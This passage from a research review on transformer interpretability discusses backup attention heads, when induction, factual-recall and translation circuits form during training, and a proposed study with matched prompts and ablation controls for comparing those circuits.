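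### Backup heads

Ablation can also mislead because of backup heads, which normally contribute little to a task but contribute more when another head is missing. Suppose head A raises the logit of "oak" by 3 and head B raises it by 0.5. If B's contribution grows to 2.5 once A is gone, removing A lowers the logit by only 1, so the ablation understates A's normal contribution by two-thirds.

Simple redundancy has a similar effect even if no head changes its behaviour, as with the induction heads in the small models that Singh and colleagues trained. Xu found a related pattern in Pythia 1B. Removing the heads that attend to the recipient's name raised accuracy on the gift task by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the giver's name lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, rather than the 26 expected if the effects added up, and the model then gave the wrong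 name a higher score on average.

Backup heads make it harder to interpret a result in which nothing changes, and every double dissociation contains two such results. When Feucht and colleagues removed token induction heads, Llama 2 7B could still translate. Translation may not use those heads, or it may normally use them and other heads took over. The weaker separation for single-token words makes the second possibility worth taking seriously, at least for short words.

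This problem affects the transplants less. They show that the concept heads' outputs are enough to change which word the model produces, even though the rest of the model is still processing a different word. Removing more heads also helps, since the model should eventually run out of backups. Feucht and colleagues did this and still found a clear separation in the Llama models. But removing more heads also increases the risk of damaging the model in ways unrelated to the task.

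## When each circuit appears during training

The developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. Researchers can extract circuits from each checkpoint to see whether the circuits for different tasks form at different times. Suppose a model can continue random sequences after 5 billion tokens of training but can't name capitals until 100 billion. Recall must then need something that induction doesn't. This could be a set of heads used only for recall, or just the facts themselves, which the same heads might retrieve as soon as the model has stored them.

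It is also hard to tell why two abilities appear at the same point in training. One circuit may depend on the other, both may depend on a third part of the model, or the model may have seen enough examples by then to learn each ability separately.

### The abrupt start of induction

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form suddenly and early. In models of many sizes, heads started to match and copy repeated random sequences after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning improved over the same period. The researchers measured it by how much lower the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token) was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never developed much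 in-context learning.

The models' predictions changed as one would expect from induction. In the first paragraph of Harry Potter, they became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Most of the models saw the same tokens in the same order, so something in that stretch of data could have affected them all. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture as well. They let each head mix its key at position j, the vector that it compares with the current position, with the key before it:

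mixed key(j) = a · k(j) + (1 − a) · k(j − 1)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. When a is near 0, the key at "oak" is essentially the key for the previous word, "seven". The head can then match the final "seven" to "oak" without a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

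The researchers graded each kind of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Mixing the keys shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
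| Removing induction heads | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |

The timing evidence is rated equally strong for models of every size. The experiments provide weaker evidence about large models, because mixing the keys has less effect in them and the researchers didn't remove heads from their largest models.

### The first induction heads and the final ones

The heads that first carry out induction often differ from those that do so at the end of training. Xu examined eight to ten checkpoints of each of three models in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (June 2026). One of them, OLMoE 1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence was at least 50 times its attention to a typical other token.

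| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in all of training | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| Tokens at the first checkpoint with three or more induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion (earliest available) |
| Induction heads at the end | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Jaccard index of first and final induction heads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

These overlaps are low, but they come from very few heads. The figures for Pythia 1B imply that five heads passed the threshold at first and three at the end, including two of the original five, so one head more or less would change the index considerably. In OLMo 1B, one of the final three heads was there at the start, two joined later, and none dropped out. With thresholds between 30 and 100, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. Each model comes from a single training run, so a second run might gain and lose different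 heads.

Xu then removed some of the heads that had lost the induction pattern. In Pythia 1B, removing three of these heads just after they formed lowered accuracy on induction prompts by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training had no more effect than removing random heads from the same layers. By then, the heads mainly attended to the start of the text, so they were no longer part of the circuit.

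In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads switched from the induction pattern to attending to earlier copies of the current word. At the final "seven" in our example, they would attend to the earlier "seven" instead of to "oak". One head's induction attention fell from 156 times the typical level to about the typical level, yet removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss because accuracy on this test was only about 4–5% by then. Removing another head, which had always attended to repeated words and never had the induction pattern, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 for random heads.

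Finding an earlier occurrence of the current word is a step in induction, so some of the turnover is heads switching from one step of the circuit to another. A count based only on the induction pattern therefore exaggerates how much the whole circuit changes. Other heads may switch to different tasks, since Yin and Steinhardt found correlational evidence that some induction heads later become function vector heads.

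### Learning to recall facts

How early a model starts to recall facts depends heavily on how many it has to learn. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 8 layers and 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the model on wordings it hadn't seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by remembering whole sentences.

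The model first learned how common each answer was, such as which cities were likely birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible without information about individual people. It started to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

To find out what was changing during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different stages of training. They then trained new models from scratch, with one of these sets of patterns fixed throughout. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from very early in training, it learned more slowly than with the patterns of an untrained model, probably because the early patterns give most weight to the words that express the attribute ("was born in") and little to the name.

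This suggests that the attention heads for recall form first and the MLP blocks store most of the facts afterwards. The researchers' explanation is that training can efficiently correct a stored fact after a wrong answer only if a head links the answer to the name. Until such a head exists, the training signal is spread over irrelevant words.

Two checkpoints can also have nearly the same recall circuit at the level of heads but know different facts. When the researchers trained a finished model on facts about new people, it quickly lost much of what it knew about the old ones, but its attention patterns changed very little. A similar loss occurred in a small network without attention.

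The plateau's timing depends on the data, so it isn't a fixed property of recall circuits. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau, up to a point. In principle, a model could learn to recall a few very common facts early and need far longer for rare ones.

Models also learn real facts at different times. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts at about 40 checkpoints between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens, and at the end of training. Accuracy first reached 80% at 104 billion tokens for facts whose answer is usually a place, such as capitals, and at 293 billion for facts whose answer is a person's name, such as the director of a film. The researchers think this is because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places.

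They also traced each predicted token back through the model, kept the components whose contributions passed a threshold, and grouped these by how widely they were active. General heads contribute to tokens throughout the sentence. Relation heads contribute mainly to the answers for one kind of fact, such as capitals, and answer heads contribute only to the answers for individual facts.

| Kind of head | Number at 20 billion tokens | Number late in training | Share that kept their role from one checkpoint to the next |
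|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Relation | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Answer | 11 | 99 | 48% |

The heads most specific to a fact are thus the least stable. Hakimi and colleagues also report an IoU of only 0.2 between the answer heads in the final model and those at the checkpoint just before it. But almost 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two, so this figure doesn't show how quickly the heads change. Some of the switching may come from heads near the threshold, which can change category even if their behavior changes little.

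All 32 MLP blocks were active throughout, mostly in general roles. This looks like the MLP backbone that Hanna and colleagues found in every task's circuit. However, Hakimi and colleagues warn that their own method favours this result, partly because a block can seem general even if each of its neurons is specialised.

The study can't show whether recall heads form before or after induction heads, because its first checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and the smaller OLMo 1B already had some of its induction heads by then.

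### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for four tasks through the same training runs. They used EAP-IG to extract circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were the gift task, choosing a pronoun, giving a later year and making a verb agree with its subject. None of these is factual recall or translation, but the gift task uses induction heads.

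In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. The heads that copy the right name in the gift task appeared between 2 and 8 billion, and the model learned the task at about the same time or just after. So a model can learn a task later than induction even if the task relies on induction heads, because the task also needs other heads. Similarly, a delay between induction and recall wouldn't show that their circuits are separate.

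The heads in these circuits changed even when performance stayed the same. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 started copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for predicting the next item in a sequence lost this function as another head gained it.

To see whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model detects the repeated name in the gift task, marks it as the one to avoid and produces the answer. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected kind of head:

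share = effect of ablating the expected heads ÷ effect of ablating all heads that could feed that step

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They didn't change sharply when individual heads gained or lost a function. This held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences between them.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out. But the test somewhat favours that conclusion, because the researchers looked for an algorithm they had already found in the finished model and started only at checkpoints where every kind of head it uses was present. A share of 50% also allows for a second route that changes over time.

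These results limit what a comparison at one checkpoint can show. A model's induction and recall circuits might share six heads at the end of training but two or ten at an earlier checkpoint, even if the two algorithms stayed the same. A list of shared heads therefore describes one stage of one training run, which is not enough to conclude how models do the two tasks. The evidence would be stronger if the circuits kept sharing heads as the heads in them changed, for example if a new head replaced an old one in both circuits at once.

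Comparing circuits from different checkpoints is riskier. Xu found that the induction heads at the start and end of training overlapped by only a third, although the task was the same. If an induction circuit from one checkpoint and a recall circuit from another overlapped equally little, the difference in training could be the entire reason. The problem may be smaller in large models, because Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger models tended to be more stable. But they also saw the pronoun circuit change substantially late in training.

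### When translation appears

Few studies follow how translation develops during training, and even fewer track individual heads. The order in which models learn to copy and to translate is better documented. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. The 91 tasks included copying a string such as "gTpigTHK", naming capitals, and translating words between English and French or Spanish.

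Models learned copying first, then capitalizing letters and forming plurals, then tasks that need stored knowledge, such as translation. When Liu and colleagues dated each task by the first checkpoint with at least 80% accuracy, the order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. When they instead used the point where a model reached a fixed share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. If that share is half, a model that peaks at 20% on translation meets the threshold at 10%, which may be long before it has a useful way to translate.

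Liu and colleagues suggest that the fixed threshold plausibly marks when a circuit for the task forms. But translation and recall could both come after copying because each needs many stored words or facts, whether or not they use the same heads as copying. The study also found that tasks with similar function vectors tend to have similar learning curves. This links timing to how the model represents tasks, although tasks with similar representations could still differ in the rest of their circuits.

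*Copy First, Translate Later* (Hedderich, 2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, saved frequent checkpoints, and tested the translation of single words. The model learned to copy tokens early, along with basic language skills. Translation then developed in two phases. At first, the model relied mainly on copying and on surface similarities between words. Later, it developed more general translation mechanisms, while its copying became more refined.

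The first phase is possible because some words are spelled the same in two languages. For example, a model that copies "information" from English has also translated it into French. An early checkpoint could therefore get some translations right using the induction circuit alone. So the separation Feucht and colleagues found between copying tokens and translating may develop during training. That would fit their suggestion that the two are partly fused in Pythia 6.9B because that model had less training, though one multilingual model isn't enough to tell.

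Olsson and colleagues had earlier found a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that both copies random sequences and helps to translate. When a text repeats the same content in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in the earlier language whose translation should come next. On random sequences, it scores 0.85 for attending to the right position but only 0.20 for promoting the token there, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. They guess that later layers process its output further. They examined this head only as an example, and didn't report whether it could copy before it could translate.

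The heads for translation can also shift late in training. In their word-level study, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a further 1 billion tokens of general text, and the heads that mattered for translating English into Chinese changed markedly. Fine-tuning the same model on example translations changed them very little. A published list of translation heads may therefore become out of date after even a small amount of further training on ordinary text.

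### Training without copying

A more direct way to find out whether recall or translation depends on induction is to stop induction from developing and see what the model can still learn. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (earlier titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*). They trained billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens, but ignored the model's errors wherever an induction head could have predicted the token. In the sequence "lamp river seven oak chair lamp river", the model would get no training signal for the second "river", because "river" had already followed "lamp". The same was true of 31.7% of the tokens.

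By the end, the model that ignored copyable tokens was 66% less accurate at continuing random sequences than a normally trained model. Only one of its 128 heads ever showed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the normal model, and no sudden change occurred. A control model ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control continued random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the model that ignored copyable tokens. The loss of copying therefore comes from which tokens were ignored, not how many.

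The researchers also trained a stricter version that ignored tokens if they merely resembled an earlier pair, such as the same word with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of the tokens and lowered copying by 89%. They tested all three models with five examples in each prompt:

| Accuracy | Normal training | Copying discouraged | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 knowledge tasks | 18.1% | 18.8% | 10.0% |
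| The same, with the answer never among the examples | 12.4% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| Capitals only | 29.6% | 42.3% | 29.1% |
| 8 translation tasks | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |

The models with less copying could still recall facts and translate. The second row matters because a model can sometimes get a knowledge question right by copying an answer from the examples. The normal model correctly named the instrument a musician plays 23.9% of the time, but its accuracy fell to zero when the examples didn't include the right instrument. When copying can't help, the model with less copying does better on knowledge tasks than the normal one, and the stricter version does about as well as the normal one. The improvement may come from the remaining tokens carrying more weight in training.

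This experiment is stronger evidence about whether recall and translation depend on induction than the order in which the abilities appear. Induction always comes first in normal training, so we can't tell from the order whether the other abilities needed it or would have developed anyway. Here they still appear with most of the induction missing, so at least in these models they don't need a full set of strong induction heads or the sudden change that normally produces those heads.

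Olsson and colleagues reported an abrupt improvement, but when Şahin and colleagues used the same measure only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, the normal model showed no sudden jump. The jump therefore seems to reflect copying in particular, and it isn't a sign that recall or translation began at the same moment.

The experiment weakened induction but didn't remove it, and the remaining copying might be enough to support other abilities. Part of the induction pattern may come from the random starting weights. When the researchers gave an untrained model information about previous tokens from a partly trained one, the highest induction score among its heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Translation accuracy is very low in all three models, so the result is weak evidence about models that translate well. The main comparison uses one training run for each version, although two more sets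 of runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

Function vector heads and concept heads still formed in the model with less copying. This fits the view that translation has its own heads, which don't have to develop out of token induction heads. But a model that develops few induction heads may learn to translate differently from one with many. A normally trained model could still use its induction heads for translation because they are available.

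## What a study comparing the three tasks would need

No study has extracted circuits for induction, factual recall and translation from the same model in the same way. Such a study could use mostly existing methods, but it would need new prompts and probably some new models. The design proposed here is one option.

### Matched prompts

Published prompts for the three tasks differ in length, wording and layout, which can change a circuit even when the task stays the same. When Bayat Makou and colleagues shortened their copying prompt from 21 tokens to 11, the old and new circuits in Pythia-160m had an IoU of only 0.54. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined prompts in which a model rates a text. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit's edges about as much as using different examples. Also renaming the prompt's labels lowered the IoU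 by another 10 to 25 percentage points.

A study can avoid these differences by keeping the words and layout fixed and changing only a label:

| Task | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Word: Germany. Code: Rome. Word: Germany. Code: | Rome |
| Capital, from memory | Word: Germany. Code: Rome. Word: Germany. Capital: | Berlin |
| Translation, from memory | Word: Germany. Code: Rome. Word: Germany. French: | Allemagne |
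| Capital, from the prompt | Word: Germany. Capital: Rome. Word: Germany. Capital: | Rome |
| Translation, from the prompt | Word: Germany. French: Rome. Word: Germany. French: | Rome |

The first three prompts are the main comparison. Germany has real codes, such as "DE", but "Rome" isn't one of them. To give that answer, a model has to find the earlier "Code:" and copy what followed it, which is induction. The study should also include random sequences like "lamp river seven" to check whether the first prompt uses the same heads as the induction task in earlier research.

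The last two prompts separate the subject of the question from the source of the answer. Without them, the answer would always be in the prompt for induction and in the weights for recall, so a difference between their circuits could come from either the subject or the source. Earlier comparisons have this problem. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that the top function vector heads for tasks answered from memory and tasks answered from the prompt overlapped little in most of their models. But the first group included naming capitals and the second included detecting hate speech, so the tasks differed in much more than the source of the answer. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) likewise describes one circuit for answering from a passage and another for answering from memory. If the circuit for a capital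 given in the prompt resembles the induction circuit more than it resembles the circuit for a remembered capital, the source of the answer matters more than the subject. Induction can't be done from memory, so the design has five conditions instead of six.

Replacing "Germany" with "Spain" and "Rome" with "Athens" changes the right answer in all five prompts without changing the task. A second corruption can change the final label but keep the words, which reveals the components that detect the task. Using both corruptions avoids the mismatch between published studies, some of which changed the answer while others removed the task.

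If a model answers "Rome" to the second prompt, "oak" would be a weaker distractor. Feucht and colleagues left out pairs of words that begin with the same token, since a model that copies would seem to translate them. This rules out "France", for example. There are fewer than 200 countries, so the study would also need other kinds of word, such as "lemon", which translates as "citron" and has the colour yellow. It should include words of several tokens, because Feucht and colleagues found a clearer separation between copying and translating with these words.

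Researchers should extract a separate circuit for each kind of word and fact before combining any of them. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B from an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as good as or better than that of circuits extracted for each task separately. But when each separate circuit was tested on the other task, the addition circuit scored −0.17 and the box circuit scored 0.12. A faithful "recall circuit" based on capitals, colours and employers could likewise be a combination of three separate circuits.

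Small variations within a task can also affect whether a circuit works. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93, but this fell to 0.27 for the eighth object. The circuits worked both ways in all nine pairs of induction variants, so induction may be less sensitive to the prompt than other tasks. Rai and colleagues didn't test recall or translation. The matched prompts always have the word in the same position, which removes at least position as a source of variation.

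### With and without examples

Many studies put several completed examples before the question. If the prompt first gives the capitals of Norway, Greece and Japan, the final "Capital:" has three earlier matches, and induction heads can respond to these even though none of the examples contains the answer. Function vector heads will also respond to the examples. A circuit for recall could then share heads with one for induction or translation only because all the prompts repeat a pattern.

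*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows that examples can greatly improve a model's accuracy through a few heads. The model had to continue a sequence by one of two rules, repeating either the first item (ABA) or the second (ABB). Without examples, it followed the intended rule 1% of the time for ABA and 8% for ABB. When the researchers replaced the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads with those from a prompt with ten examples, these figures rose to 56% and 73%. Replacing the outputs of random heads outside the circuit left accuracy on ABA below 1%.

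It is less clear how far the heads differ between prompts with and without examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared examples with written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". For each kind of prompt, they listed the 20 heads that contributed most to the function vector. The two lists shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) instead found that 73% of a task's "lexical task heads" were the same for both kinds of prompt. The two studies chose their heads by different criteria, so both results could be right.

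The study should therefore use each prompt with and without examples, and compare tasks only within the same format. Prompts without examples are the better test of whether the tasks themselves share heads. Prompts with examples are still useful because some models can't do the tasks without examples, and because including them makes the results comparable with earlier research on translation.

### Models, seeds and checkpoints

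Each model must be able to do all three tasks, since there is no circuit to find for a task it can't do. This excludes many small models. Of the 493 facts tested in *Architecture, Not Scale*, Pythia-160M recalled 91 and Pythia-1.4B recalled 265. Translation is harder still for models trained mostly on English. The study must test each model's ability with its own prompts, because ability can depend on the format. Pythia-160M failed at induction when only one token was repeated, but Bayat Makou and colleagues measured 98.7% accuracy when five tokens were repeated.

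Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B are reasonable candidates because Feucht and colleagues have already tested all three on copying and translation. Llama 3 8B uses grouped-query attention, while the other two give each head its own key and value matrices. Testing all three would help separate effects of the attention design from effects of the task, although the models also differ in their training data. Results from one model may not hold for another, even in the same family. Merullo and colleagues found that the ten most important heads for the gift task and the ten for the colour task had five in common in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL.

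A claim about language models in general needs evidence from several training runs with different random seeds, because one trained model is only one sample of how training can turn out, however many prompts it is tested on. The seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of the same small model and matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. This matters for recall and translation because many of the heads reported for them are in middle layers. Researchers would also have to match heads between runs by what they do, because head numbers are arbitrary.

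The best public resource for such a study is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which has ten training runs for each of five model sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run. But the largest models have only 410 million parameters, and the training text is English. The models are probably good enough to compare induction with recall of common facts, but not to study translation.

Models of the same size from these runs had similar accuracy, but their answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Different models may therefore recall different facts, so the study should use facts that all ten recall correctly. Two of the ten largest models also had sudden jumps in training loss and unusual accuracy, so researchers should report results for those two separately.

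Checkpoints from one training run can show whether two circuits keep sharing heads as the heads in them change. In OLMo 2 7B, for instance, Feucht and colleagues found that some of the main concept induction heads were first good at copying single tokens. However, these checkpoints are not independent samples, because each develops from the one before.

### Overlap and ablation

The study should use two attribution methods, such as EAP-IG and RelP, and rely mainly on results that both support. Li and Subramani found only a weak correlation (0.36) between the two methods' scores for the same components, so a difference between tasks found with one method might not appear with the other. The study should also use at least two granularities, such as whole heads with MLP blocks and whole heads with single MLP neurons. Both include heads because induction depends on them, and circuits made only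 of MLP neurons leave them out.

The researchers can then place each overlap between tasks on a scale from its floor (chance) to its ceiling (circuits from two separate halves of one task's prompts):

adjusted overlap = (IoU between tasks − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means as much as between two extractions for the same task. *Judge Circuits* reports all three figures needed for rating tasks. Circuits from two halves of the same data had an edge IoU of 65–80%, circuits for different rating tasks had 24–49%, and random sets had 0.7–5%. Values near the middle of these ranges give (0.36 − 0.03) / (0.72 − 0.03), or about 0.48. Circuits for different rating tasks therefore overlap about half as much as two extractions for the same task, although the raw figure of 36% makes them look mostly different.

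The ceiling varies greatly between studies. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an IoU of 0.8 to 1.0 between repeated extractions, much higher than Méloux and colleagues found with resampled prompts. Researchers therefore have to measure the ceiling for each task and model instead of using a published value.

A study would need to remove circuits of equal size one at a time and test all three tasks after each removal, to measure how much each task depends on each circuit. The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less for this test than for measuring faithfulness. In Li and Subramani's component circuits, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

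The random controls matter more, and there should be several, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated one control in Pythia 1B with eight more random sets and found that its surprising result had depended mainly on which heads were drawn. It recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect. *Where Animacy Lives* uses a stricter test, which compares the top-ranked edges with the most damaging of 100 other sets. Removing the 20 top-ranked edges from GPT-2 reduced faithfulness to 0.014, while removing the most damaging other set of 20 left it at 0.758.

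### Three invented results

The tables in this part use invented numbers to show what each hypothesis predicts. Each number is a drop in accuracy, in percentage points. The model starts at 100% because the researchers use only prompts it answers correctly. Removing a random set lowers accuracy by about 5 points.

If the three tasks use separate circuits, each should suffer mainly from losing its own:

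| Invented: separate circuits | Without induction circuit | Without recall circuit | Without translation circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Factual recall | 5 | 70 | 10 |
| Translation | 5 | 10 | 75 |

The specificity gaps are 75, 62.5 and 67.5 points, and every pair of tasks shows a double dissociation.

If the tasks combine general parts with a few specific ones, removing any circuit should harm all three, but each task should suffer most from losing its own:

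| Invented: general and specific parts | Without induction circuit | Without recall circuit | Without translation circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 80 | 50 | 55 |
| Factual recall | 45 | 75 | 50 |
| Translation | 50 | 55 | 80 |

Each gap is now 27.5 points. The researchers could check this interpretation by removing only the parts unique to one circuit. If it is correct, the off-diagonal losses should fall to about the level of the random control, while the diagonal losses should stay well above it.

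If one retrieval procedure uses the same parts for all three tasks, it should hardly matter which circuit is removed:

| Invented: one shared procedure | Without induction circuit | Without recall circuit | Without translation circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 75 | 70 | 75 |
| Factual recall | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Translation | 75 | 70 | 75 |

The gaps are between 2.5 and 5 points. But Li and Subramani found similarly small gaps between tasks as different as addition and science questions, so this table alone would be weak evidence for a shared retrieval procedure. The study also needs an unrelated control task, such as addition. If addition also lost 70 points, the shared parts would be ones the model needs for almost everything. If it lost only 10, they would be more specific to retrieval.

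A real table could well fall between these cases. Removing the circuit for either recall or translation might impair both tasks, while induction gets worse only when its own circuit is removed. We would expect this pattern if recall and translation share late MLP blocks.

Ablation also can't rule out a shared procedure that runs on different components, which would give the first table too.

### Swapping parts of circuits

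Swapping parts between circuits can test whether different components do the same job. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this in three models that process both images and text. One of their five tasks was factual recall about a person or landmark that was either named or shown in a picture. They split each circuit into three parts: the components that act on the data (the name or picture), those that act on the question, and those that act at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

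After adjusting for chance, the text and image circuits had almost no overlap in the data part, 12% in the question part and 38% in the answer part. The researchers then swapped matching parts between the two circuits and measured faithfulness. Swapping the question or answer parts had little effect, so largely different components seem to perform the same function there. Swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness as much as replacing them with random components.

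The matched prompts suit this method because they line up almost token by token. Researchers could take the components that act on "Germany" in the recall circuit and put them in the translation circuit. If the translation circuit still works, the model probably processes the word the same way in both tasks, even if it uses different heads and neurons. Researchers could also swap the components that act on the label and at the last position.

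The results would be harder to interpret than in the original study, where both circuits answered the same question. Here one circuit must produce "Berlin" and the other "Allemagne", so a failed swap at the last position might only mean that they promote different words. A successful swap can also mislead, because the two parts may already share the components that matter most. The random replacement in the original study doesn't rule this out, because it removes the shared components too. A stricter control would keep them and randomise only the rest.

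*Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) gives another reason to test function as well as overlap. In a Qwen model, the circuits for seven tasks based on ordered sets, such as months, weekdays and musical notes, had a median neuron IoU of only 0.12. But interventions that used one task to repair another worked better than matched controls.

### Cost and existing tools

The five conditions, each with and without examples, plus random sequences and addition, make 12 sets of prompts. Following Li and Subramani, the researchers could use 1,000 prompts per set for extraction and 200 for testing. EAP-IG takes about 12 passes through the model for each prompt and RelP about 3, counting forward and backward passes. With ten random controls for each ablation and swap, the total for one model is:

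| Step | Calculation | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting circuits | 12 sets × 1,000 prompts × 15 | 180,000 |
| Removing each circuit | 12 circuits × 12 sets × 200 prompts × 4 | 115,200 |
| Random controls for these | 10 × 115,200 | 1,152,000 |
| Swaps and their controls | 20 ordered pairs × 3 parts × 11 × 200 prompts × 4 | 528,000 |

The factor of 4 accounts for two methods at two granularities, and the swaps use only the five conditions without examples. Resampling the prompts to measure stability takes almost no extra computation if the researchers store each prompt's scores, because they only need to average them again.

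This comes to about 2 million passes per model. Three large models, ten earlier checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and ten PolyPythias models would take about 45 million. According to Méloux and colleagues, exact patching takes two passes for every edge and prompt, which is 65 million for a single task in GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompts. The passes in the proposed study require more computation because most of its models are larger. Even so, with prompts of about 30 tokens, a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 30 hours for the large models, though prompts with many examples would take longer.

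Much of the software and data already exists. EAP-IG has public implementations, and Feucht et al., Rai et al. and Nikankin et al. have released their code. Li and Subramani took four of their tasks, with corrupted prompts, from the *MIB* benchmark, but none of the four is induction or translation. The researchers would have to write the matched prompts and adapt the swapping code to compare different tasks.

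The most important missing resource is a set of multilingual models trained from several seeds. Training one model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 70 days on the same processor, so five seeds would take almost a year, compared with little more than a day for the measurements on the existing large models. Until such models exist, the comparison of induction with recall can use ten training runs, but comparisons with translation will have to rely on a few models that differ in much more than their seeds.
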